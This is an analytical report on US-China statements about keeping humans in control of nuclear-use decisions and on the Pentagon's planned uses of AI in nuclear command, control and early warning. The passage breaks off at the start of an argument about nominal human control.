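The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) contain the same sentence on nuclear weapons, except for the verb. The Chinese readout left out the sentence on military AI, which looked like a disagreement until the ministry published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) a few hours later. A single Chinese readout of a later meeting may therefore also leave out things that China has accepted.

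Sullivan called the sentence an agreement. Vaddi says "I wouldn't call it an agreement", although he thinks it shows that both countries have the same intent. He also counts an identical sentence in two readouts as a win in arms control diplomacy with China. Vaddi's description is more accurate, because both leaders affirmed a "need" without saying what their governments would do about it. By contrast, the United States said in its 2022 pledge what it "will" do.

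Sullivan didn't claim much for the agreement either. He said nobody had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and that the long-term danger was two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on anything in either field. "You need to start somewhere", he told reporters. Asked whether Trump's team had given any assurance that it would keep the agreement, he said "No, obviously not".

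### What "human control over the decision" covers

Of the four test cases, the Lima sentence really deals only with case D, a launch without a President's order. A program that launched nuclear weapons by itself would be making the decision that both leaders said a human must control. The Lima sentence addresses this case more directly than the 2022 pledge does.

The word "control" still leaves some room for interpretation. A leader who switched on an automatic retaliation system in a crisis, like the Soviet Perimeter, could claim that doing so counted as controlling the decision. He would have made that decision hours or days before the launch, without knowing about the attack that triggered it. That seems a poor fit for "control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", especially if the leader is dead when the missiles leave, but the text does not settle the question.

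Cases A and B come before the decision. Software could delete warning data before anyone saw it, or draft every strike option on the President's list, and he would still make the choice. The American pledge has a separate word for this stage, "informing", which the Lima sentence lacks, although one can reasonably argue that a leader has little control over a decision if a machine has selected everything he sees.

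Case C comes after the decision, so software could confirm the President's identity, write the launch message and send it to the crews. This would conflict with the Lima sentence only if the software altered or invented an order, since the missiles would then be launched on a decision no human had made.

The Lima sentence adds almost nothing to what the United States had already promised. It is useful mainly as a limit on China. China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, so for China case D would mean automatic retaliation. The Pentagon expected much of the Chinese arsenal to be at higher readiness by 2030, according to the Reuters report. If Chinese leaders came to rely on launching quickly after a warning, they would have more reason to automate, and the promise would matter more than it did in 2024.

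### Busan and Beijing

Trump and Xi resumed their meetings in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, the same week that American diplomats repeated the full 2022 wording at the United Nations. Public accounts of the Busan meeting were mostly about trade. Euro2day's *Mπέσεντ* summarizes a Financial Times interview in which Treasury Secretary Bessent discussed China's threat to cut off rare earths and the truce that followed. He was unlikely to bring up nuclear command in that interview, so his not mentioning it is no evidence of whether Trump and Xi discussed it.

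The best-known results of the Beijing summit in May 2026 were also economic: a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. It is less clear whether the leaders said anything about nuclear decisions at either meeting. Some indirect evidence comes from the Congressional Research Service, whose survey of nuclear risk reduction, updated on 19 November 2026, still cites the 2024 statement when it discusses human control between the two countries. Its analysts would probably have cited a later repetition if they had known of one. Trump and Xi could have affirmed the principle privately, but that would not reassure anyone else.

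### Washington, September 2026

AI was a main subject of Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. Days earlier, Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York, mainly to discuss AI, and proposed that the two governments notify each other of problems. China's commerce ministry confirmed that its senior trade negotiators had held their first talks on AI with the Americans, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*.

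At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to ensure "that the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had already posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his term for AI, "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) took the post to mean that Trump did not intend to negotiate limits.

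Xi's remark resembles the Lima sentence, but he was talking about AI development in general and did not mention weapons. A government could keep every AI laboratory under strict human supervision and still install software that could launch its nuclear weapons by itself.

The White House fact sheet on the visit announced a US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for SI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes both passages. According to the copy of the fact sheet in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), Trump also advocated arms control negotiations between the United States, Russia and China. No published account of the fact sheet mentions a clause on human control of nuclear weapons.

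This omission deserves more weight than most of the silences since January 2025, because the comparable American document from Lima included the sentence and this one discussed both AI and nuclear arms. But Trump had just publicly ruled out limits on AI, and his staff may have had little wish to renew something Biden had negotiated. I read the omission as a sign that the White House did not consider the Lima sentence worth repeating that week, and as weaker evidence that anyone had decided to drop it.

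The incident channel might still reduce nuclear risk if an American AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into a Chinese military network by mistake. Washington could use a working channel to explain quickly that the intrusion was an accident and not the start of an attack. But the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would share, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center at CSIS, had predicted a hotline before the summit and told the Los Angeles Times that its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it.

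The dialogue is poorly staffed to take up nuclear command. On the American side it grew out of Bessent's talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng, and on the Chinese side trade negotiators took part. These officials know about chips and tariffs, and none of them runs a warning system or writes launch procedures. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, by China's account of the summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. That promise looks more relevant. The memorandum could help officers clear up a misunderstanding, but it would not require either country to keep a person in its own chain of command.

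### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, includes both remarks and his statement that competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

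Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons when he described it. He did say in the same interview that there had been a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), but he treated that as another topic.

Still, launching a nuclear weapon is about as major as a military action can be, so if Bessent's account is accurate, what the two governments agreed rules out case D. It may also cover more than what was agreed in Lima. If a warning filter deletes a radar track, or software picks targets for a strike option, that is arguably a military decision made by SI, and "any" such decision would require a human.

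I doubt that either government means "any military decisions" literally. That would forbid a missile interceptor from firing automatically at an incoming warhead, and the Pentagon wants more autonomy in such weapons. The United States also opposed international rules on autonomous weapons the same month. The second half of Bessent's wording, on major actions, is probably closer to what the leaders discussed, and it does not affect cases A and B.

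Bessent's wording is also weaker than the Lima sentence, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. In case C, crews who turned their keys after software had composed and relayed the order would be involved. So would an officer who approved a machine's recommendation without reading it. The phrase "decisions that SI makes" also suggests that the machine decides and the human joins in, though that may only be because Bessent was speaking off the cuff.

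Bessent heads the Treasury, which has no role in nuclear command. But he is the lead American official on relations with China and traveled with Trump, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report carried by Mint. He also spoke under his own name, unlike the Pentagon official who described the policy in February. The White House's rapid response account then posted the remark on social media, so the President's staff evidently approved of it.

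### What Trump and Xinhua said

Trump's own descriptions were looser. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026) in the Epoch Times report *Bessent*. He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". On the day of the meeting, he told NBC that they thought some minimal limits were a good thing. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026) in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. In a speech at the same summit, he rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI.

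These remarks are compatible with Bessent's account, since a President can oppose rules for companies and still want a person to decide on a nuclear strike. But if the leaders did not define their limits, the precise wording about military decisions may be Bessent's own.

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a different version, reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", in the English quoted by Rediff (2026). In the fuller version in the Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, Xi also asked for more communication and coordination. He had said nearly the same in Washington.

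Xinhua therefore reported a proposal by Xi, while Bessent reported an agreement between the two leaders. The Chinese wording doesn't mention military decisions, and "AI remains under human control" could refer to any use of AI, civilian or military. That wording doesn't contradict Bessent's account, and China's first readout from Lima also left out something that a spokesperson later confirmed. But the Shenzhen agreement so far fails Vaddi's modest test, which is that the same sentence appear in both readouts.

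No joint text on AI seems to exist, and the White House does not appear to have published a fact sheet on the bilateral meeting. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more information but had received no answer when Frudd's report came out. Fakti's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* notes that Bessent did not make clear whether the leaders had agreed on any written mechanism or schedule. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), published more than a week after the meeting, still noted in its headline that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

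### The three-power declaration

Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a short declaration on four points: reform of the United Nations, more production of refined fuel, immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war. The full text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* does not mention AI or human control.

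The nuclear point reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan said in 1984 and the United States and the Soviet Union jointly adopted in 1985. It also promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release ‘peace declaration’ from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the leaders set no timetable, and that Putin acknowledged the declaration was not ambitious and nobody would have to comply with it.

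The declaration's omission of human control is weak evidence about the American position. Russia would have had to accept any wording on the subject, and it has never agreed to the American formula. The declaration also has only two sentences on nuclear weapons and leaves out most of nuclear policy. Still, a sentence on human control might have been natural there, since two of the three leaders had reportedly just agreed that AI should not take major military actions by itself.

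The declaration shows that the White House could publish a text that day when it had one. According to Ozimek, all three governments released versions that differed mainly in the order of the names. There is no comparable text for the agreement on military AI.

| Statement | Where it appeared | Names nuclear weapons? | Names AI? | What it asks of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Matching sentences in two readouts | Yes | Only in the sentences around it | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
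| Washington, September 2026 | White House fact sheet and a separate Chinese readout | Not in connection with AI | Yes | Nothing reported |
| Shenzhen, Bessent's version | Television interview | No | Yes | Involvement in military decisions, no autonomy in major actions |
| Shenzhen, Xinhua's version | State news report of Xi's remarks | No | Yes | Control of AI in general |
| Three-power declaration | Text published by all three governments | Yes | No | Nothing |

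### Whether anything followed

The Congressional Research Service writes that it is "unclear" whether the United States and China have taken any steps in line with the 2024 statement. Its survey was last updated on 19 November, the day before Bessent's interview, and includes the three-power declaration. Bessent's account would not have changed the finding much, since he described another statement, not a step to carry out the first.

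"Unclear" is accurate because some possible steps would be secret. China may have issued an internal rule against automatic launch, or it may have done nothing. Vaddi explains that putting the shared statements into practice would require understanding how each country is integrating AI into its military, which both keep well hidden. Neither government has publicly offered the other such information.

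The record on simpler measures is not encouraging. Telling a rival about a missile test in advance is far easier than showing it how launch orders are transmitted, and it reveals less. But in May 2026 the State Department said that the five recognized nuclear powers had not yet reached consensus on US proposals for missile launch notifications and crisis communications. On 6 July China tested a submarine-launched missile and reportedly gave Washington little advance notice.

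There is still a fair case that the two countries have made progress. China first made the Lima statement in November 2024, and by the end of 2026 Xi was raising human control of AI at one summit after another. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing research institute, told CBS News that the working-level talks and military dialogue announced in September could make stability between the two countries more durable. Even if those talks never cover nuclear command, they give officials a regular place to raise problems. Xi also called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises when he met Trump and Putin, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

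Skeptics answer that the leaders keep issuing statements without doing enough to back them up. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the declaration's line on nuclear war but told Reuters, "We need much more than rhetoric". I think the skeptics are right that mechanisms are missing. Two years after Lima, there is no agreed definition of human control, no exchange on how either side maintains it, and no known official responsible for following up on the agreement.

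The missing mechanism matters less to the narrower question of whether the American commitment has held, because the United States made its pledge before China said anything and repeated it in the spring of 2026 without asking for anything in return. Shenzhen adds some evidence about Trump personally. The earlier reaffirmations came from diplomats and an unnamed official, whereas Bessent attributed a principle of human involvement to Trump, who alone can order a nuclear strike and who approves the secret guidance. The evidence is secondhand and Trump's own words were vague, so it should raise confidence only a little. He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and putting the Lima sentence into both readouts there would take no new negotiation.

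## What AI is planned to do in nuclear command and control

Strategic Command wants AI in the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems the Pentagon is now rebuilding. Its leaders have talked about using AI to defend networks against hackers, sort warning data and help people decide faster. No official is known to have proposed letting AI launch a weapon. Contractors and commentators have described more ambitious uses, so it matters whether a claim about nuclear AI rests on a funded program, an official's stated intention, a contractor's account of its own product or an outsider's inference.

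### What the Pentagon is replacing

The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that nuclear command, control, communications and early warning would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. The total consists of $78 billion for early warning, $41 billion for communications and $35 billion for command and control. About half, $79 billion, would pay for modernization, and the rest would keep current and future systems running.

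The estimate was $37 billion higher than the office's estimate from two years earlier. Part of the increase comes from moving the ten-year window to later, more expensive years, and part from the Space Force's plans for many more satellites to detect and track missiles. The cost could easily rise again, because the budget office worked from the Biden administration's March 2024 request to Congress and assumed that each program would stay on budget. It separately allowed $78 billion for overruns across all the Defense Department's nuclear programs, without dividing the sum among them. A proportional share for NC3 and early warning would be about $21 billion.

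General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command until late 2025, grouped the equipment by three tasks: detecting an attack, helping the President decide and directing the forces. The Pentagon is replacing equipment for all three while keeping the old systems working.

Several of the big contracts are recent. In April 2024 the Air Force hired Sierra Nevada Corporation to build a new flying command post, the Survivable Airborne Operations Center, for about $13 billion, with work due to end in 2036. In December 2024 the Navy chose Northrop Grumman to develop the E-130J, an aircraft that will relay orders to submarines, for about $3.5 billion. In July 2025 the Space Force gave Boeing a $2.8 billion contract for communications satellites that should keep working through jamming and nuclear attack. The Space Force expected the first satellite in 2031. These were the terms at signing, and large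 military programs often cost more and take longer than planned.

Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman, is partly an NC3 program. The Air Force plans to put new command and communications equipment into 450 silos and 45 launch control centers, replace the cables between them with optical fiber and equip some aircraft to command the missiles remotely. In 2020 the Pentagon expected Sentinel to cost $78 billion. By July 2024 its estimate was $141 billion in the same dollars, and most of the recent growth came from the silos, the launch centers and the transition between missiles. The Congressional Budget Office considered it unlikely that Sentinel would enter service in May 2029 as planned. Some Minuteman missiles could still be on duty in 2050, so any new software for launching missiles may have to work alongside the old equipment for decades.

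None of these figures shows how much the Pentagon spends on AI in NC3, because the budget office divides costs by function and does not list AI separately. The $78 billion for early warning will buy sensors whose data AI might sort, but it would be wrong to cite that sum as funding for nuclear AI.

NC3 also has no single office that could install AI throughout the system. The armed services buy and operate the systems, while a center at Strategic Command sets requirements and engineering standards for all of them, according to written answers that Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee before his confirmation (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). If the center and a service disagree, the dispute can go up to a council of senior officials and finally to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. AI will therefore probably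 enter NC3 one program at a time. A rule on which steps need a person would fit well in the center's standards, since they reach the engineers who build the systems.

### Strategic Command on who decides

Cotton gave the most complete official account of AI in NC3 in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 26 March 2025, about nine weeks after President Trump took office. In *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, Cotton (2025) said that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that "AI will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". He then repeated the 2022 pledge almost word for word, including the phrases "in all cases", "all actions critical" and "informing and executing".

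This testimony strengthens the case that the pledge survived the change of administration. The diplomatic statements with similar wording came at least seven months later, and the Pentagon's February 2026 assurance came from an unnamed official who mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Cotton testified under his own name, as head of the command that oversees NC3, before a committee that could question him. His testimony is the only known statement since January 2025 in which a Pentagon leader used the full formula.

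Cotton's testimony is limited as evidence because he was describing national policy that he did not set. He had also held the post under President Biden, and nine weeks into a new administration his staff may have reused previously approved language. Still, the sentence remained in testimony of a kind the Pentagon normally reviews before a commander submits it.

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, omits the word "human" when he quotes Cotton's testimony that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making". Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, agrees with Cotton that people must decide, so he probably dropped the word by accident. But the shortened quotation could describe a machine that makes decisions, which Cotton did not propose.

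Correll has said less about the pledge and more about the military advantages of AI. In his written answers of October 2025, he replied "Yes" when senators asked whether the President should be the sole authority for starting and ending nuclear use. The question was about proposals to limit the President's power, but his answer also excludes giving that authority to a machine. His answers on NC3 do not mention AI, but he promised to "explore all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to keep the network reliable, which does not rule out any technology.

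When he took command, Correll talked about turning a "data advantage" into a "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025). Cotton had similarly said in October 2024 that AI and data analysis improved deterrence, but he had also stressed the need for a human decision in the loop.

At his command's symposium in Omaha in August 2026, Correll listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current tasks, alongside NC3 modernization, according to Salem, in *STRATCOM*. The list does not show that he meant AI inside NC3. At an intelligence conference in Tampa that month, he said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control would have "a profound, possibly existential advantage".

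Correll wanted the United States to develop AI in a way that "preserves human judgment and reduces the risks of miscalculation". GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* also reports that he said AI would not replace humans for key decisions, but this is the reporter's paraphrase. If he used the word "key", it is as open to interpretation as "critical" is in the pledge. Preserving human judgment is also a weaker requirement than keeping a human in the loop for every critical action. A speech to intelligence staff can't be expected to use exact policy language, though, and nothing Correll said contradicts Cotton.

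Both men expect AI to help with the shortage of time, but they describe the benefit differently. Cotton told senators that modernization would "expand Presidential decision space" and that AI would accelerate decisions. These aims are compatible if software sorts data faster and the President gets the time saved, but they conflict if commanders use that time to act sooner. Correll worries that adversaries will act sooner. He warned in Tampa that they could use AI to support targeting "in ways that compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026). If both sides speed up, neither may have more time than before.

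### Defending the networks

The best-documented use of AI in NC3 is cyber defense. Cotton wanted a "tailored incorporation" of AI and data analysis to help staff understand activity on NC3 networks and respond in time. Such software typically learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it, such as a terminal contacting an unfamiliar machine.

Monitoring NC3 networks is a funded program, but using AI to do it is something officials have only said they intend. Congress directed Strategic Command to run a Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, which is meant to give NC3 a standard way of monitoring its networks, from individual sites up to the whole enterprise. Correll wrote that NC3 cybersecurity had made "tremendous strides" over two years, thanks partly to money that Congress had set aside for it. Cotton described the pilot as compatible with other analytical tools, in a passage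 whose heading covers both cybersecurity and AI, but he did not say that the pilot runs on AI.

In a June 2026 interview with the online journal War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp also named cyber defense as an example of continuing work on nuclear AI, which they otherwise considered a low priority (Scharre and Depp 2026). They have written about AI and nuclear stability since before the Trump administration. Their view supports the official account, though they may partly be relying on the same public testimony.

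Cyber defense looks like the least controversial place to begin using AI, since a program that watches for hackers does not assess an attack or choose a target. The risk depends on how the program responds when it finds something suspicious. A mistaken alert wastes some of an analyst's time, but a program that disconnects part of the network by itself could mistakenly cut off a radar in the middle of an attack or block the President's order on its way to the crews.

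Cotton mentioned "response capabilities" as well as sensing and monitoring, but did not explain whether the response would be automatic. Automatic disconnection would belong to case A if it stopped warning data from reaching people, and to case C if it stopped a launch order. The 2022 pledge would seem to require a person to approve either kind, because losing the link could change what the President knows or what the forces do. The argument for automatic disconnection is that an intruder can do a lot of damage in seconds, and forged data might be worse than no data. Engineers could address both concerns by letting the software isolate ordinary office machines while a person decides about any link that carries warnings or orders. Nobody has said publicly whether Strategic Command uses such a rule.

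### Sorting the warning data

The case for AI in early warning grows stronger as the number of sensors increases. The Space Force wants many more satellites, and Correll also wanted to add "non-traditional" sensors to the official warning system. He argued that real-time data from more sources would make warnings more accurate and help commanders better advise national leaders. He did not mention AI in that answer, but staff would have trouble comparing so many sources by hand in the few minutes available.

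Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, described plans for software that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss. The announcement shows official intent but doesn't establish that such software is in service. Similarly, Correll said in Tampa that he wanted to combine data from space-based sensors with intelligence. He said AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst could, which would leave more time to warn leaders.

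In 2024, Northrop Grumman was already developing software to remove false missile tracks. The contractor claims the software would reduce false alarms, but no test results are public, and it is unclear whether the Space Force has put it into use.

Outsiders have suggested other tasks for AI. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or examine sensor readings for patterns that indicate a fault. Faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms, so catching a bad sensor quickly could improve safety. Agahi presents these as possible uses and does not identify a program that has adopted them.

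All of this falls under case A, software that filters warning data before a person sees it. Software that fused satellite and radar data into one picture before anyone looked might weaken the safeguard of two independent sensors, because a single software error could affect how both sources appear. The President would then hear that the satellites and radars agreed, when one program had processed both incorrectly. Software that examined the two sources separately would preserve the safeguard.

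Showing analysts the separate sensor reports next to the fused picture could avoid this problem, as could having a second program, built by other engineers, check the first. Fusion could also uncover a disagreement that tired staff would have missed. But it is unclear from the public descriptions whether analysts would keep access to the separate reports, which matters more to the pledge than whether the software uses AI.

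### Forecasts, options and maintenance

Official statements are vaguest about decision support. Correll said in Tampa that AI could provide decision-support tools and wargaming systems that quickly model missions to support leaders' objectives, according to GovCIO Media. Such a system might calculate whether bombers could get past an air defense, or simulate an enemy's possible moves after a strike. Correll was speaking about the strategic level, which for his command includes nuclear war, but he did not announce a program for drafting nuclear options.

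Cotton wrote in his testimony that a new digital engineering environment could help "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture". This goes further than network defense, since that architecture could include planning and even the transmission of orders. It also implies that the adoption had not yet happened in March 2025. Cotton asked for data scientists in the same passage, which suggests that his command lacked some of the people it would need.

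Peters proposes that the Pentagon build models of how Chinese leaders make decisions, using profiles of individual leaders, assumptions about China's aims and the current position of forces on both sides. Planners would enter a possible American strike, and the model would estimate the probability of each Chinese response. In his invented example, the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance that China does nothing, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii.

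Peters also imagines the President ordering a commander to respond to a Chinese nuclear strike without widening the war. The commander would ask the model which of several nuclear options was most likely to end the fighting and which was most likely to provoke an all-out response. The model would be one input among others, and people would choose the target and the course of action.

This is case B or very close to it, because a ranking can influence the President's list of options as much as the drafting does. Peters argues that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use it. Whether it can would be hard to establish, because no country has ever answered an American nuclear strike. The model would have no direct cases to learn from, and nobody could check whether events it rates as 10 percent likely happen a tenth of the time. Engineers could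 test it on conventional crises, but leaders may behave differently once nuclear weapons are involved.

In Peters's favor, human advisers have the same lack of experience. But a President who hears an adviser say that China would "probably" not use nuclear weapons knows that this is a judgment. The figures in Peters's example, which imply a 12 percent chance of nuclear attack, look like measurements. Such a model could help if used early, to make planners think about reactions they had overlooked. Using it to choose between nuclear options in a few minutes seems much riskier.

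On ChinaTalk, Pranay Vaddi, the former White House official, described a less ambitious use. He said software could help planners identify targets that other weapons had already destroyed and track where one American warhead might disable another. He was speculating about what would be useful and did not say the Pentagon planned to do this.

Maintenance gets even less attention. Detecting faulty sensors comes closest, but that is still an outside suggestion, and Cotton does not mention maintenance in his passage on AI. This is slightly surprising, because old equipment and scarce spare parts are among his main complaints. Software that predicted which radio or power supply would fail next could be useful without falling under any of the four test cases, as long as it did not switch equipment off by itself.

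### Acting before a missile leaves the ground

*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a June 2026 investigation in The New Republic, argues that promises about a human in the loop have drawn attention away from "left of launch" operations. These are attempts to stop an enemy missile before it takes off, by hacking or sabotage, or by bombing the launcher. The name comes from a timeline on which events before the launch are to the left.

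The idea is older than the current interest in AI. The magazine traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo involving the heads of the Army and the Navy, who wanted cheaper ways to defend against missiles. It reports that the Obama administration used such methods against North Korean missile tests. The first Trump administration then included attacks on launchers in its missile defense policy. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected at the time that this amounted to an ability to strike first, and that Russia and China would not regard it as defensive. The idea remains official policy, and in his January 2025 order on a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, President Trump asked for ways to defeat missiles before launch.

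The investigation's main evidence that AI is entering this work concerns one company, Rhombus Power. Rhombus has a $200 million Air Force contract to supply an AI platform for "strategic decision making". A trade magazine reported in 2024 that the company tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, advises Rhombus and has written that it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the US government did.

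The contract is a funded program, but its published purpose does not mention disrupting missiles. The magazine infers that connection from the tracking work, which it describes as "suggesting" a potential use. Tracking launches is useful for preventing them, but also for diplomacy, warning allies and judging whether an enemy keeps its promises. The evidence shows that the government buys AI to predict military events, but not that it uses this company's product to prepare attacks on launchers.

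The company's record is also hard to interpret. According to The New Republic, its software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 percent, were accurate. That average is a poor guide to how well it predicts rare events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts ask such a program on 1,000 tense days whether an enemy is preparing a nuclear launch, and the enemy is doing so on only one of them. If the program is right 78 percent of the time on both kinds of day, it would raise about 220 false alarms and have a 22 percent chance of missing the real preparation. Only about one alarm in 280 would be genuine. The program might be much more or much less accurate about nuclear launches than about its average question, but the published average doesn't show which.

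Better detection can also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials told Politico that their product had helped during fighting between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation, though it could have looked like it. Outsiders cannot easily check this contractor's claim about its own success. It is plausible, though, because a commander who can see what is happening at a base has less reason to assume the worst.

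John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, has warned against using AI to monitor another country's nuclear forces continuously on land, at sea and in the air. A government that thinks its missiles are no longer hidden may disperse them, put them on higher alert or decide to fire them before it loses them. The use of AI that Vaddi hopes for could create the same danger. In his example, the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying a mobile missile launcher in a forest if its information were slightly dated. A conventional weapon circling nearby could destroy the launcher instead. The United States might then need fewer nuclear weapons, but the launcher's owner would probably feel less secure.

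Scharre and Depp gave nearly the opposite assessment in the same month. They said that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. For NC3, their assessment fits the evidence better than the magazine's claim that AI is coming to the nuclear arsenal. The public record contains one monitoring program, some development work on warning data and many general statements. Correll himself said in August that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into use.

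The two accounts conflict less than they seem to because they are mostly about different systems. Scharre and Depp call intelligence analysis and conventional planning the Pentagon's priorities, and attacking a missile before launch requires both. They also say that the Pentagon used AI to support both in the 2026 war with Iran. Software that finds conventional launchers can find nuclear ones if it has the right data, and some countries use similar vehicles for both. Nuclear AI in the narrow sense can therefore remain a low priority while AI becomes more important to the search for nuclear missiles.

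Strategic Command's plans make this more than a theoretical possibility. Cotton told senators that it was running a two-year joint test of how to combine conventional, cyber, space and other means with nuclear operations. The aim is to prepare options in peacetime that commanders could refine in a crisis. He did not connect the test to AI, but in 2024 he had said that superiority in AI "allows for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". This is better evidence for the magazine's concern than the Rhombus contract because it comes from the responsible commander, but it is still a statement of intent, and he didn't say that AI would look for missiles to attack.

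The human-in-the-loop pledge gives little protection here because it covers only US nuclear use. If AI predicted a Chinese launcher's location and an officer ordered a conventional strike there, the pledge would not apply, even if the strike led China to use a nuclear weapon. It would apply only if the prediction reached the President as a reason to consider nuclear use. The software would then be helping to inform him, and the pledge's full wording requires a person to have examined the software's output.

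### The documented uses and the four test cases

| Use of AI | Evidence | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting intruders in NC3 networks | Funded program for monitoring, official intent for the AI | None if it only alerts staff; A or C if it cuts links by itself |
| Removing false missile tracks | Development for the Space Force; its benefits are a contractor claim | A |
| Fusing satellite, radar and intelligence data | Official intent | A |
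| Modeling missions and wargames | Official intent, not limited to nuclear war | B, if planners use it for nuclear options |
| Forecasting reactions to a strike | Outside proposal | B |
| Finding missiles to stop before launch | Funded contract for decision support; the link to attacks is an outside inference | Mostly outside the four; A or B if it informs a nuclear decision |
| Writing or authenticating a launch order | No known plan | C |
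| Launching without a President's order | No known plan | D |

Most of the documented work falls under case A, while case B exists mainly in speeches and proposals. The law is also most permissive in case A, since Congress named early warning among the promising uses of AI. It is also the case where outsiders have the most difficulty telling whether AI is helping an analyst or deciding what the analyst sees.

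Case C deserves more attention than it gets, because the Pentagon is spending heavily on the aircraft, satellites and cables that carry a President's order, and new equipment gives engineers a chance to automate steps that officers now perform. No official has announced that AI will confirm the President's identity or compose the message. But official accounts of the new systems emphasize reliability and speed, and Cotton did not exclude the transmission of orders when he said he hoped to bring AI into the nuclear architecture. The only limit anyone at Strategic Command has publicly placed on that hope is his promise to keep a person in every action critical to executing a decision.

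No public official plan gives AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Cotton ruled it out in his testimony, Correll has affirmed the President's sole authority, and the Pentagon official who spoke in February 2026 denied that any such policy was being considered. A secret plan is possible, but it would contradict sworn officers and offer the United States little. Chris McGuire, the other former official on ChinaTalk, thinks fully autonomous nuclear weapons might add only marginally to what land-based missiles and crewed systems can already do, and he would be comfortable with a firm rule against them for the foreseeable future.

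## Whether a human in the loop still decides

The United States could comply with the wording of its pledge and still let software determine a nuclear decision. Officers might read every warning report, the President might choose an option and crews might turn their keys, but a program might already have determined what the reports contained and which option came first on the list. Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) that a human in the loop, "while necessary, is woefully insufficient". Whether he is right depends on what these people could still see, question and refuse.

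### How control could become nominal

The argument has four premises:

1. The President depends on information that other people and machines have filtered.
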